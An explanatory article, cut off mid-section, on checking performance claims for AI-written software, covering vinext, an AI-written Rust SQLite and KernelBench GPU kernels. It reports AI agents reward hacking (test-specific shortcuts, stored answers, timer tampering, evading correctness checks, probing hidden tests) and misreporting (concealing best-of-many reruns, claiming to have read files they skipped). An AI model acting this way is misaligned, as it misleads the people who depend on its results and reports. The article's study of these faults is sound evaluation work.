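# Verifying performance claims for AI-generated software in markets and procurement

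## What a performance claim says and why it is now cheap to make

A performance claim is a statement that one program is faster, smaller or cheaper to run than a named alternative. Makers of databases, compilers, processors and web frameworks have published such claims for decades, usually based on a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing programs, with rules for running and scoring them. More and more of the programs behind these claims now come from coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little supervision. An agent can work on existing software for days until its benchmark score improves. Some of the resulting programs are faster for everyone who uses them, but others with similar benchmark gains are slower on the work a user has in mind.

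Buyers use performance claims to choose between products and to estimate how much hardware they will have to buy. Investors read them as evidence that a young company has technology its rivals lack. Open-source maintainers weigh a claimed gain against the extra code they would have to look after. Regulators treat a published claim as a statement of fact and use it to judge whether a company misled its customers or shareholders. All of them need to know whether the claimed number holds for the case in front of them, which is harder to establish than whether somebody once measured it.

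### The six parts of a claim

"Our parser is three times faster than the standard one" sounds complete, but nobody could test it as it stands. A testable version fixes six things:

- The program: which version, with which features switched on. A parser that ignores half the file format has less to do.
- The baseline: the program and settings against which the claim compares. An old release, or a new one with its optimisations off, is easy to beat.
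- The workload: the inputs and operations on which someone measured both programs.
- The metric: time to finish, requests per second, peak memory, the monthly bill.
- The machine and settings: the processor, the number of cores, the operating system, whatever the caches already held.
- The method of summary: the arithmetic that turns many measurements into one number.

The developer usually picks all six, so a claim can be literally accurate and still mislead. Suppose the new parser splits its work across 64 cores and takes a fifth of a second to start them. It is much faster than the old one on a ten-gigabyte file. But a user who parses thousands of tiny files on a laptop incurs the start-up delay every time, and the work takes longer than before.

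Developers may do this without intending to. In *Launching the Framework Performance project* (2026), the JavaScript performance group e18e said it was building shared benchmarks of web frameworks because each team measures performance differently and is more likely to measure itself in categories where it knows it does well. The group wanted to show many metrics side by side because it thought a single number was too simple.

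Differences in machines and settings can distort a comparison even when both sides run nearly the same code. Cloudflare, a company whose servers host and protect other firms' websites, investigated an outside benchmark that had shown gaps of up to 3.5 times between hosting platforms, far more than modern server processors differ. Its engineers traced the gaps to many small causes, including poor tuning of Cloudflare's own infrastructure, different JavaScript libraries on each platform and faults in the test. They added that the benchmark did not represent the processor time for which Cloudflare bills, so a buyer would have been wrong to treat the 3.5 as a price difference. Cloudflare had an interest in explaining the gaps away, but a week of fixes did make its service faster, so some of the difference was real.

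### Speedup, and how to average it

A speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new program's running time, so a value above 1 means the new program is faster. This ratio is clearer than a percentage, because "400% faster" can mean either four or five times the speed.

Most benchmarks contain many tests, so someone has to combine many speedups into one figure. The usual method is the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n speedups. An example with two jobs shows a property of the geometric mean that the ordinary average lacks. The old program takes 10 seconds for the first job and 90 seconds for the second. The new program runs the first job 4 times faster, in 2.5 seconds, and the second at half the speed, in 180 seconds.

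The new program's speedups are 4 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 2.25, which favours the new program. If the new program is the baseline instead, the old program's speedups are 0.25 and 2, and their average of 1.125 favours the old program. These results contradict each other. The geometric mean is √(4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.41 for the new program and 0.71 for the old, so it favours the new program whichever one is the baseline.

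That makes the figure consistent, but it doesn't make it relevant to any particular user. For a user who runs each job once, the total wait rises from 100 seconds to 182.5, even though the program is correctly described as "1.41 times faster". The geometric mean gives both jobs equal weight, whereas the user's wait is the sum of their running times.

Whether the new program saves a user time depends on how often they run each job. If the short job runs k times for every run of the long one, the old program needs 10k + 90 seconds and the new one 2.5k + 180. They tie at k = 12. A user with fewer than twelve short jobs per long job loses by switching, and a user needs about 25 to get the advertised 1.41. The software engineer Dan Luu, in *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026), made the same objection to his own summary of a suite of text-search tests. The geometric mean gave every test equal weight,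 although the tests probably did not matter equally, and to choose better weights he would have had to know how people search text in practice.

### Vinext: an accurate headline and its conditions

Next.js is the most popular framework for building websites with React, a library for user interfaces. Its developer, Vercel, competes with Cloudflare in website hosting. In February 2026, Steve Faulkner announced Cloudflare's alternative, vinext, in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*. Faulkner, an engineering manager, had directed an AI model to reimplement Next.js's programming interface on top of Vite, an existing build tool. The work took under a week and cost about $1,100 in model fees. His opening paragraph claimed that vinext "builds production apps up to 4x faster" and produces client bundles, the code that a visitor's browser downloads, that are up to 57% smaller.

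A production build turns source code into files a server can deploy. Developers wait for this step, which visitors to the site never see. Faulkner disclosed most of the conditions later in the same post, and the project's README gives the rest. Best of JS's *vinext* reproduces a September 2026 version of the README.

| Part of the claim | Cloudflare's choice | What may differ for a reader |
|---|---|---|
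| Program | vinext in its first week, covering 94% of the Next.js 16 interface | An application that needs the missing features |
| Baseline | Next.js 16.1.6, with type checking, code-style checks and static pre-rendering off | A later release, or the default settings |
| Workload | One application with 33 routes | A shop with thousands of product pages |
| Metric | Build time and compressed bundle size | Serving speed, or start-up of the development server |
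| Machine and settings | GitHub's automated test machines, with two cores | A build server with many cores |
| Method of summary | Mean over repeated builds, with the better of two configurations in the headline | The other configuration |

The last row accounts for most of the headline. Next.js built the test application in 7.38 seconds. Vinext took 4.64 seconds with Vite 7 and its bundler Rollup (a bundler combines source files into the ones that ship), a speedup of 1.6. With Rolldown, a newer bundler then due in Vite 8, it took 1.67 seconds, a speedup of 4.4. Changing the version of Vite underneath the AI-written code therefore made the build 2.8 times as fast. Even the 1.6 compares Vite's bundler with Vercel's, so neither number isolates what the AI contributed. Commenters quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* made the same point,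 and one gave the credit to "human-built Vite". Who produced the speedup hardly matters to someone deciding whether to switch, but it matters a good deal to an investor who takes the 4.4 as evidence of what one engineer and an AI can achieve.

Cloudflare did not make its other benchmark choices to favour vinext. By default, Next.js renders static pages during the build, which vinext could not do at launch. Leaving that step on would have slowed Next.js and widened the gap, so Faulkner turned it off. But turning it off also hides a disadvantage of switching. Pre-rendering slows the build but speeds up serving, and a site made of static pages loses that benefit if it moves to a tool without the feature. Faulkner wrote that the benchmarks did not measure serving performance, that one application was not a representative sample, and that readers should take the results as "directional, not definitive".

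The disclosure was good by the standards of the trade, but its placement was not. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* noted that the announcement buried the project's experimental status midway through, well below the speedup and the description of vinext as a drop-in replacement. The September README states more carefully that vinext is not yet a drop-in replacement for every application.

Later measurements gave a different result for one metric, cold start, which is the time a development server takes to start with nothing prepared. The project measures it over ten runs in random order, clearing Vite's cache of prepared dependencies before each. When vinext reached its first beta in July 2026, *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* summarised the published figures, in which vinext tended to build faster and produce smaller bundles, but Next.js started faster from cold. A team that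 builds twice a day and restarts its server twenty times might well prefer Next.js.

Part of the reason may be that the baseline had changed. Vinext's launch numbers were measured against Next.js 16.1.6. About a month later, on 18 March 2026, Lai and Neutkens (2026) announced version 16.2 with development start-up "~400% faster". For version 16.3, the Next.js developers reported a further cut of over 15% in cold starts on complex applications. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that a disk cache made repeat builds on automated build servers up to 5.5 times faster. That figure applies only when an earlier build has left something to reuse, so it would be wrong to simply divide the old 7.38 seconds by it. But a team whose build servers keep their caches can no longer use the February comparison.

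Vercel's own claims need the same reading. The company said version 16.3 cut memory use by "up to 90 percent". That matches the result on its dashboard, where memory use fell from 21.5 gigabytes to 2, or about 91 percent. An early adopter's memory use fell from around 4 gigabytes to 1.5, or roughly 63 percent, which is still a large saving but below the headline figure.

Cloudflare released vinext 1.0 on 28 September, and *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) described it as production-ready and no longer an AI experiment. The first release of the independent e18e benchmarks, in November, covers Next.js and eight other frameworks or versions, but not vinext.

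### A database rewrite that passed its own tests

Vinext became a usable product, though it was unclear how widely its performance figure applied. A second case from early 2026 was a much worse failure. In March, a post on the blog Katana Quant reported measurements of an AI-written version of SQLite in the programming language Rust. SQLite is a small database engine used in phones, browsers and many other programs. The rewrite passed its own tests, but it was 20,171 times slower than the original at primary-key lookup, one of the most common database operations, which fetches a row by its unique identifier. At that ratio, a lookup that takes SQLite a tenth of a millisecond would take the rewrite about two seconds.

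A database program can pass its correctness tests and still be slow. A correctness test fetches a row and compares it with the expected one. A database normally keeps its rows in a tree sorted by key, so a lookup reads only a few pages of storage. A program that reads the whole table instead can return the same row. Unless a test has a time limit, nothing fails, and an agent instructed to make the tests pass has no reason to keep working.

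Averaging could also have hidden the problem. If a rewrite doubles the speed of nineteen tests in a suite of twenty but is 20,171 times slower on the twentieth, the geometric mean is still 1.18 times faster. A developer could publish that figure in good faith, even though any application that looks up rows by key would become unusably slow.

The post does not name the project, and no later fix or reply from its developer has come to light. FrankenSQLite, a Rust reimplementation of SQLite that was public in the same month, resembles the description, but the link is unconfirmed. A table near the top of its README compares it with SQLite, listing one writer at a time for SQLite and many for FrankenSQLite. The introduction presents the single writer as a bottleneck that caps throughput on any number of cores. Much further down, a status section explains that the document "describes the target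 end-state architecture". The code that ran at the time held its tables in memory and saved the database by writing out the whole file. The tree-based storage layer existed and had extensive tests, but ordinary connections did not yet use it. The problem is with the first of the six parts, because the table compares SQLite with a design.

### Seconds to make, hours to check

People have always been able to rig a small test. Large benchmark suites offered some protection, because raising the score on dozens of varied programs took rare skill, whether or not the gain was genuine. Luu recalls when buyers judged workstations by the SPEC suites, standard sets of programs for testing processors. Compiler engineers at the hardware vendors looked for tricks that would speed up a single program in the suite, and Sun found one that made a program 12 times faster. Only a firm with a lot to sell would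 pay for that expert labour.

An agent needs far less. Someone gives it the code and the benchmark, and it repeatedly changes the code, runs the benchmark, and keeps the change if the score went up. Faulkner built vinext with a similar loop, using tests in place of a score. He defined a task, had the AI write the code and its tests, merged the result if the tests passed, and gave the AI the error messages if they failed. He thought this worked because Next.js had thorough documentation and thousands of existing tests, which let the AI check its work mechanically. A public benchmark suite also allows mechanical checking, which makes it easy to game.

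The loop keeps any change that raises the score, even if the score rises for a bad reason. One such reason is overfitting, where gains on the tests used in development do not carry over to other workloads. If every file in a benchmark is under a megabyte, a program can come to rely on small files even though nobody asked for that. Another is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. A program might store its answer on the first run and return it on the timed ones, and some agent-written code for graphics processors has achieved its timings through similar tricks. Such a program may skip the work altogether, unlike an overfitted one, which does real work quickly on a narrow range of inputs. The standard defence is a holdout, a set of tests kept from the developer and the agent until the final measurement. Luu had an agent build a text-search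 engine that appeared to beat a leading rival on a large public suite, but the result did not carry over to a holdout.

Luu says that building something that could fake such a result used to require knowledge of search algorithms, processor instructions and compilers, but now takes a few minutes of typing. He had told his agent not to overfit, and a developer who never checks how the agent reached its score can publish a false claim in good faith.

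Checking a performance claim has not sped up nearly as much as making one. A sceptical reader has to obtain both programs, work out which versions and settings the developer used, rerun the tests, read the code for shortcuts, and then try a workload of their own. Luu estimates that a claim takes seconds to generate and minutes to hours to understand. He used to look into most of the benchmark claims he came across, but gave up because there are too many. He sees a bogus one at least weekly, often from a project that has rewritten a well-known program in Rust or a startup that wants to raise money or make a sale. What a buyer should believe about an unchecked claim therefore depends on incentives as much as on measurement.

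Luu has tried having another agent do the checking. Its verdicts correlated with the ones he would have reached himself but were often quite wrong. He also found that agents design benchmarks poorly, so even a real improvement can be impossible to recognise from the test setup an agent wrote for it. This is one engineer's experience, and he counted nothing systematically. He meant to finish the post in about half an hour and warned that it might contain wrong numbers. The agent in his search-engine experiment was GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken, and checking may yet get easier. Still, it is hard to dispute that checking a claim takes more work than making one, since a claim needs only one favourable set of choices and a check has to consider the others.

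Some AI-made speedups are still real. Even the weaker vinext configuration built the test application 1.6 times faster. Its bundles were also smaller, and according to the project's analysis, about half the difference comes from removing library code that the application never uses. Luu thinks that serious performance gains are easier to achieve than ever, and that companies are probably making many of them without announcing them. He expects much of the benefit to come from specialised code. When he worked on the index of Microsoft's search engine Bing, one very senior engineer had written several different compilers for it, because each part of the system needed a different balance between compile time and the speed of the result. Hardly any company could afford that much specialised engineering. An agent can now do a rougher version of this work for a tiny fraction of the price, and the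 resulting program may be slower than a general-purpose rival on the public benchmark but faster on the one workload its owner runs.

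## How a measured speedup gets inflated

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, or GPU. A neural network runs as a long series of kernels, each doing one operation on large arrays of numbers, such as multiplying two matrices. Few developers write their own kernels. Most use PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, which calls kernels that specialists at NVIDIA and elsewhere have tuned for years. A faster kernel saves money every time the network runs, so many research groups now have AI models write kernels. These groups have measured the kernels' performance more carefully than is usual for AI-written software.

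Much of this work uses KernelBench, a Stanford suite of 250 problems. Each problem is a PyTorch program, and the model must write a replacement that gives the same output in less time. The measured speedup can be too high because of a slow baseline, narrow test inputs, a loose error tolerance, lower numerical precision, work that the replacement skips or has stored from an earlier run, interference with the timer, or overhead that nobody measured.

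### A slow baseline

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 paper by a team from Meta and Stanford, tested seven models on every KernelBench problem using NVIDIA's H200 chip. Each model wrote five kernels per problem without any feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. Under the usual rules, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43. With a better baseline and some hidden test inputs, its score fell to 0.88, so its kernels were slower on average than the PyTorch code they replaced.

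The new baseline differed from the old one by one line of code. Recent NVIDIA chips contain Tensor Cores, units that multiply blocks of numbers much faster than the chip's general-purpose cores. PyTorch uses them for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the user switches on a format called TF32, which rounds the numbers a little before multiplying them. Neural networks lose almost no accuracy from this rounding, but KernelBench left TF32 off. A model could therefore record a large speedup by calling NVIDIA's matrix library with TF32 on, though any PyTorch user could have had the same speedup by switching on the setting.

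Changing the baseline caused most of the drop in measured speedup on problems that chain several operations together, where matrix multiplication often takes up most of the time. On these problems, GPT-5.5's speedup fell from 1.67 to 0.88 with the new baseline, then to 0.85 with the hidden inputs.

Even the corrected baseline gave the models an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues did not use PyTorch's compiler, which merges operations automatically. They left it out partly because it fails on some programs and partly to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) compared each kernel with the fastest of three baselines, two of which used the compiler. On one kind of table lookup common in recommendation systems, the compiler alone made PyTorch about four times faster, so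 a kernel three times faster than plain PyTorch would have been slower than the compiled version.

The same kernel can have very different speedups depending on the baseline. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents write a kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer, a part of many language models that sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks. The kernel was 92.68 times faster than the PyTorch reference. In the official evaluation of a 2026 contest, it was 1.71 times faster than FlashInfer, an existing library of tuned kernels. Both numbers are correct, but the second is the relevant one for anyone who already uses FlashInfer.

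Reference programs in these benchmarks mainly define the right answer. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) released NVIDIA's own suite, *SOL-ExecBench*, in March. Its references are written for readability and portability, and the developers warn against treating them as strong baselines. They found that a kernel could be ten times faster than the reference and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

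### Narrow inputs and tiny tests

The most extreme score in *KernelBench-Verified*, a speedup of 374, went to a program GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, one of the simplest operations in the suite. ReLU replaces every negative number in an array with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. The program checked whether the array had the exact dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. For arrays of any other size, it contained a real ReLU kernel, so a test that varied only the dimensions would not have exposed the shortcut.

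One such score also distorts the average. A score of 374 raises the geometric mean of 100 kernels by 6 percent if the other 99 only match PyTorch.

To catch these shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on four sets of inputs that the models had not been told would be tests: the original numbers, and those numbers tripled, divided by 100, and with their signs reversed. They counted a kernel as incorrect if it failed on any set, and excluded it from the average speedup. The hidden inputs made the most difference for single operations, where they lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. Comparing against the TF32 baseline lowered it further, to 0.90.

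The team also counted the problems each correction affected. On 53 of the 250, at least one model lost half or more of its speedup when measured against the new baseline. On another 29, at least one model had a kernel that passed the old tests but failed the hidden ones. Both happened on 6 more problems, and neither on the remaining 162. The baseline therefore explains more of the fall from 1.43 to 0.88, but the hidden inputs exposed a worse fault, because those kernels gave wrong answers.

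Some of the faults look accidental. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a textbook shortcut that loses accuracy when the two quantities are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 on the tripled ones. Nothing in the code refers to the test, but the original inputs covered too narrow a range to reveal the fault.

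Testing a kernel on four sets of inputs can still miss errors. The researchers asked two AI models to inspect the code of all 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six kernels, and the researchers judged four of these to be cheats. One had mixed up rows and columns in a calculation that ended by averaging about a billion random numbers, and the average came out almost the same either way. The true number of wrong kernels was higher, because the paper also describes eight that only one model flagged as incorrect simplifications whose output happened to fall within the tolerance.

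Small inputs can also inflate a speedup. Starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, however little work the kernel does. Suppose each start takes 5 microseconds, and PyTorch uses four kernels where the new program uses one. If the work itself takes 4 microseconds, the total time falls from 24 microseconds to 9, a speedup of 2.7. If the work takes 7 milliseconds, the same 15-microsecond saving is only 0.2 percent of the total. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the suite's own developers, found dozens of problems that ran in microseconds and enlarged their inputs. The running time of its ReLU test rose from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

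### Error tolerance and precision

Computers round the numbers they calculate with, and two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order will differ slightly. A benchmark therefore has to accept small errors. KernelBench accepts an output ŷ when every element satisfies

|ŷ − y| ≤ t + t·|y|

where y is the reference output and t is the tolerance. For BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, t is 0.01. If every correct value is smaller than 0.01, then a kernel can return nothing but zeros and pass.

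In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues reported that this was true of 4 of the first 60 KernelBench problems. The clearest case is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The test row has 393,216 entries, so the average fraction is about 0.0000025, roughly 4,000 times smaller than the permitted error.

Two AI-written softmax kernels in the researchers' own results had passed the error check with wrong outputs. One scored 283 after writing only 0.3 percent of its output, and the researchers investigated it only because the hardware could not have run that fast. The other was harder to spot because its score, 1.741, was believable, and for two days the team took it for their best result. It split each row into 384 pieces and made each piece sum to 1, so each whole row summed to 384 instead of 1. The researchers now divide the total error by the size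 of the correct output, so an all-zero answer counts as 100 percent wrong at any scale.

A stricter tolerance can inflate a speedup when the average covers only kernels that pass. Zhang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001 for 32-bit numbers. When they tightened it to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's speedup on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the stricter limit excluded kernels that add up very long lists. These kernels accumulate rounding errors and also tended to be slow. The researchers argue that many of them were correct, and their case for the looser limit is reasonable. But their finding that no model beats PyTorch at any level of difficulty depends partly on the choice of tolerance, so a speedup should always be reported with the share of problems it covers.

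Tolerance also determines how far a kernel can lower its precision. GPUs process short numbers much faster than long ones. On NVIDIA's B300, the peak Tensor Core rate for 16-bit numbers is 30 times the ordinary 32-bit rate. A kernel can convert its inputs to 16 bits, compute, and convert the result back to 32 bits, so its output looks like a full-precision program's. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the application and on what the baseline is allowed to do. The TF32 setting that made PyTorch faster also gives up some precision, and a comparison is fair only if both programs are allowed the same loss of precision.

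### Skipped work and interference with the clock

Lin and colleagues provide the best counts of how often agents try such things. They ran a team of agents on their suite of 235 problems to produce strong baselines for later users, and screened every submission with automatic checks and an AI model that read the code. They rejected 589 submissions, 14.5 percent of the total.

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
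|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work done where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored answers returned during the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The largest group is also the most debatable, since Lin and colleagues allow lower precision on problems where the result stays within tight limits. The next three groups, which together make up about 7 percent of submissions, are harder to excuse because the kernel either did not do the work in the measured time or falsified the measurement. The figures count only attempts that the screening caught, and they come from one set of agents on one suite, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

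The agents also used stored answers in their early work on the mixture-of-experts kernel. They could read the whole benchmark and had noticed that it reused its inputs. Luo and colleagues saw speedups above 1,000x as a result.

The best-known public case dates from February 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that rewrote PyTorch operations in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. It had published the kernels, and outsiders soon ran them. They found that one kernel with a large claimed speedup was three times slower than PyTorch.

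Sakana apologised and thanked the readers who had spotted the fault. It said the agent had found a weakness in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, along with other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. The company strengthened its tests and began revising the paper and its results. Nothing in the episode suggests that Sakana meant to deceive anyone. Its researchers believed a number that their own system had produced, and a reader could correct them quickly only because the code was public.

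Fixing each weakness as it appears has not ended the problem. Stanford Scaling Intelligence wrote that new exploits emerge after each fix and are often harder to detect, and it advises reading the code of any high-scoring kernel. More capable models have not reliably behaved better, either. In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a range of software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. In some cases, the model tried to learn what was in a hidden test suite.

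### Memory and the rest of the program

A kernel can save time by using more memory, for example by keeping a second copy of the data in a more convenient order. GPU memory is expensive and limited, and a program that exceeds it crashes. KernelBench did not measure memory. Zhang and colleagues did, and found that 28 percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory at their peak than PyTorch. Its kernels saved memory on 82 percent of the single operations but on only 36 percent of the complete neural networks, which are closest to what a user would run.

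Using more memory does not always make code faster. Gemini 3 Flash rearranged the weights of a small network in advance to avoid a step that NVIDIA's library already handles with almost no overhead. The resulting code used 1.81 times as much memory and ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed.

A kernel's speedup is also a poor measure of how much faster the whole program runs. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and becomes σ times faster, the program's running time falls by a fraction s(1 − 1/σ). A speedup of 1.235 therefore cuts the running time by about 0.6 percent if the operation's share is 3 percent, and by 7.6 percent if its share is 40 percent.

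Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares in seven real workloads. In large language models, most of the time went to matrix multiplication and attention, for which NVIDIA and others already supply excellent kernels. Operations that an AI-written kernel might improve took up only 8.9 to 16.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent in a recommendation system answering requests. The researchers estimated that AI-written kernels could realistically save 8.6 percent of the running time in the recommendation system, but only 1.3 to 2.5 percent in the language models. They tested one batch size per workload on one type of GPU, so the exact shares will vary, but a kernel advertised as "1.2 times faster" will not cut a language model's bill by a sixth.

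### The agent's own report

Many developers learn about a speedup from the agent that produced it. The agent runs the tests, chooses which results to mention and writes the summary, which may then appear in a README or an announcement with few changes.

Owen and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined such reports closely in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better method for training a language model. They gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

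When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only briefly, and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's report left them out. Both reports described the new methods at length, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they relied on.

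GPT-5.6 Sol's method gave a small improvement, on a generous reading 35 percent as large as the human method's. But it also made training slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at equal running times and excluded the gains from reruns, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

The same trick works on timings, although the task concerned the quality of a trained model rather than the speed of a program. If scores vary randomly and follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the average, even though nothing has improved. Agarwal and colleagues had to withdraw three claimed speedups after retiming the kernels, and concluded that single measurements tend to be optimistic.

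Agents also report checks they have not made. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text and compared their reports with logs of what they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some files. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. When agents made such false claims, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. A sentence like "verified on all test inputs" in an agent's summary is therefore weak evidence unless the logs support it.

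### Specialisation and exploitation

Fitting a program to known conditions is normal engineering. One GPT-5.5 kernel in *KernelBench-Verified* handled exactly 64 channels, the number used in the test. A channel is one layer of the data, like the red layer of a photograph. Because the number was fixed, the compiler could lay out all 64 steps in advance and keep the intermediate values in the chip's fastest storage, which made the kernel 2.2 times faster than PyTorch. If given more than 64 channels, the kernel would skip the rest without reporting an error.

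Both AI inspectors called this a cheat. The researchers overruled them because human kernel engineers do the same and the kernel is correct for the problem as stated. For the same reason, the researchers' hidden tests change an array's values but never its dimensions. The ReLU shortcut also relied on the test's dimensions, but it gave wrong answers on ordinary arrays of that size.

A speedup claim for specialised code is valid only if the program still gives correct answers on everything the claim covers. A company that runs one model with 64 channels gains a real speedup from a kernel written for that size. In a general-purpose library, the same kernel would be a serious bug because it would give wrong answers for other sizes, and the claim "2.2 times faster than PyTorch" would be false. The developer can avoid the problem by stating which sizes the program supports and making it reject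 the others.

A program can be correct on every input and still have a headline speedup that depends on which inputs were tested. Luo and colleagues had their agents write a kernel that picks the 2,048 most relevant entries from a sequence. If the sequence is no longer than that, every entry qualifies, and the kernel skips the scoring step. This is a good optimisation, but 69 of the 128 test workloads were short enough to benefit from it. Their speedups ranged from 477 to 5,366, while those for longer sequences ranged from 107 to 756. The published figure of 1,101 combines both groups, so a user with long documents should expect a much smaller speedup.

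A speedup can also be worthless even when it involves no cheating. Three KernelBench problems contained a sequence of operations whose result is always zero. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned zeros directly, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. The code was correct for any input, so the flaw was in the benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the three problems.

### Genuine gains and newer agents

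GPT-5.5 made many real improvements despite the average of 0.88, beating PyTorch on 53 percent of the problems. One of its best kernels computed GELU, a function similar to ReLU but smoother. PyTorch ran seven kernels in a row for this and wrote the whole array to memory after each. The new kernel did everything in one pass, was 8.5 times faster, used about half the memory and passed all the hidden tests. When the team repeated the experiment with BF16 numbers, for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the chained operations.

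These results also understate what current systems can do. The team tested its models in May 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The models also could not run and improve their code, as coding agents normally do. Zhang and colleagues expect that feedback from running the code would make the kernels faster but could also help a model adapt to the hidden tests. Agarwal and colleagues confirmed speedups for the later GPT-5.6 on 22 of 56 problems, with a median speedup of 1.235, measured against the fastest of their three baselines.

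Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than most of those in the Meta study, wrote the contest kernel that achieved a 1.71x speedup over FlashInfer. They worked in a loop of planning, coding and measuring, and used about 1.9 billion tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge) across the project's three kernels. People set the rules and redirected the search when it stalled, but wrote none of the kernel code. The speedup was slightly higher than the 1.68x of the top entry in the contest's track for AI-assisted kernels.

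Beating the code a company already runs can be hard. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) gave six coding agents operations recorded from a live AI service and weighted each operation by its share of the running time. The best agent reached 10.7 percent of the speed the hardware allows, and none matched the kernel already in use.

The newest models did far better in November on a different kind of task. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to convert 30 standard numerical programs from ordinary C into GPU kernels, with no limit on time or cost. They hid the tests and measured the results against an estimate of the hardware's limit. On the kernels that passed, Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 2.0 times that limit and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.6.

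A program can exceed the estimate because the estimate assumes the original algorithm at the original precision. In 66 solutions the agents had moved work to shorter number formats, often splitting each 32-bit number into several short ones so that the fast units could process them without losing the accuracy. The researchers checked the results against a more precise calculation. Lower precision was a legitimate source of speed here, although it was the most common reason for rejection in NVIDIA's suite. The 2.0 is not a speedup over existing GPU software, so it cannot be compared with the 0.88. The hidden tests again missed some faults. A separate agent looked for bugs by running the finished kernels on other permitted inputs, and its findings disqualified another 28 solutions.

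## Measuring the claim again independently

Outsiders corrected Sakana's figures by running its kernels themselves. This is called independent reproduction: someone with no stake in the result measures the claim again. A careful reproduction has eight steps, and the early ones take so little work that they are worth doing even for a claim nobody plans to test in full.

1. State the claim exactly: program, baseline, workload, metric, machine and method of summary.
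2. Compare the claimed time with the least time the hardware would need.
3. Build both programs from source.
4. Tune the baseline as carefully as the developer tuned the new program.
5. Check that both programs give correct outputs, including during the timed runs.
6. Run the old and new versions in random order on the same machine.
7. Report an interval for the speedup, not the best run.
8. Repeat the measurement on other machines and other workloads.

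The first step often fails for lack of information, even in research. *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout, 2007) examined 50 conference papers on the speed of Java programs and found that 16 did not describe their measurement method. When the method is missing, a reproducer has to ask the developer or guess, and should publish any guess with the result. Some software licences also forbid publishing benchmark results without the vendor's consent, so a reproducer should read the licence first.

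### The developer's setup and a new one

The ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, defines a result as "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the same experimental setup, using the original authors' code and data (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A result is "replicated" when a different team obtains it with a different setup, using materials that team developed completely independently. The ACM swapped the two definitions in 2020 to match other sciences, so the words have the opposite meanings on papers it certified before mid-May of that year.

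It makes sense to test a performance claim on the developer's setup first. If the speedup doesn't appear there, the number was wrong or the published description is incomplete. If it does appear, a buyer still knows little about their own workload. Someone who repeats Faulkner's build test with the same application and versions should get a speedup near 4.4, but won't learn what speedup a shop with thousands of product pages would get. Testing on a new setup can answer that question, but if the result differs, the cause could be the processor, the workload or an error in the original measurement. Changing one thing at a time makes the cause easier to find.

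The ACM's definition of replication doesn't quite fit commercial software. No buyer will rewrite a vendor's database from scratch to check its speed, and a rewrite wouldn't test the claim anyway, because the claim is about the vendor's program. An outsider can instead develop the test independently, including the workload, the scripts and the timing code. This is worth the trouble because everyone who runs a faulty test gets the same wrong answer. For example, anyone who reran GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel on KernelBench's original inputs would have found an enormous speedup again.

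### A lower limit on the running time

A processor can do only so many calculations per second, and its memory can deliver only so many bytes. These two rates give a minimum running time for any task:

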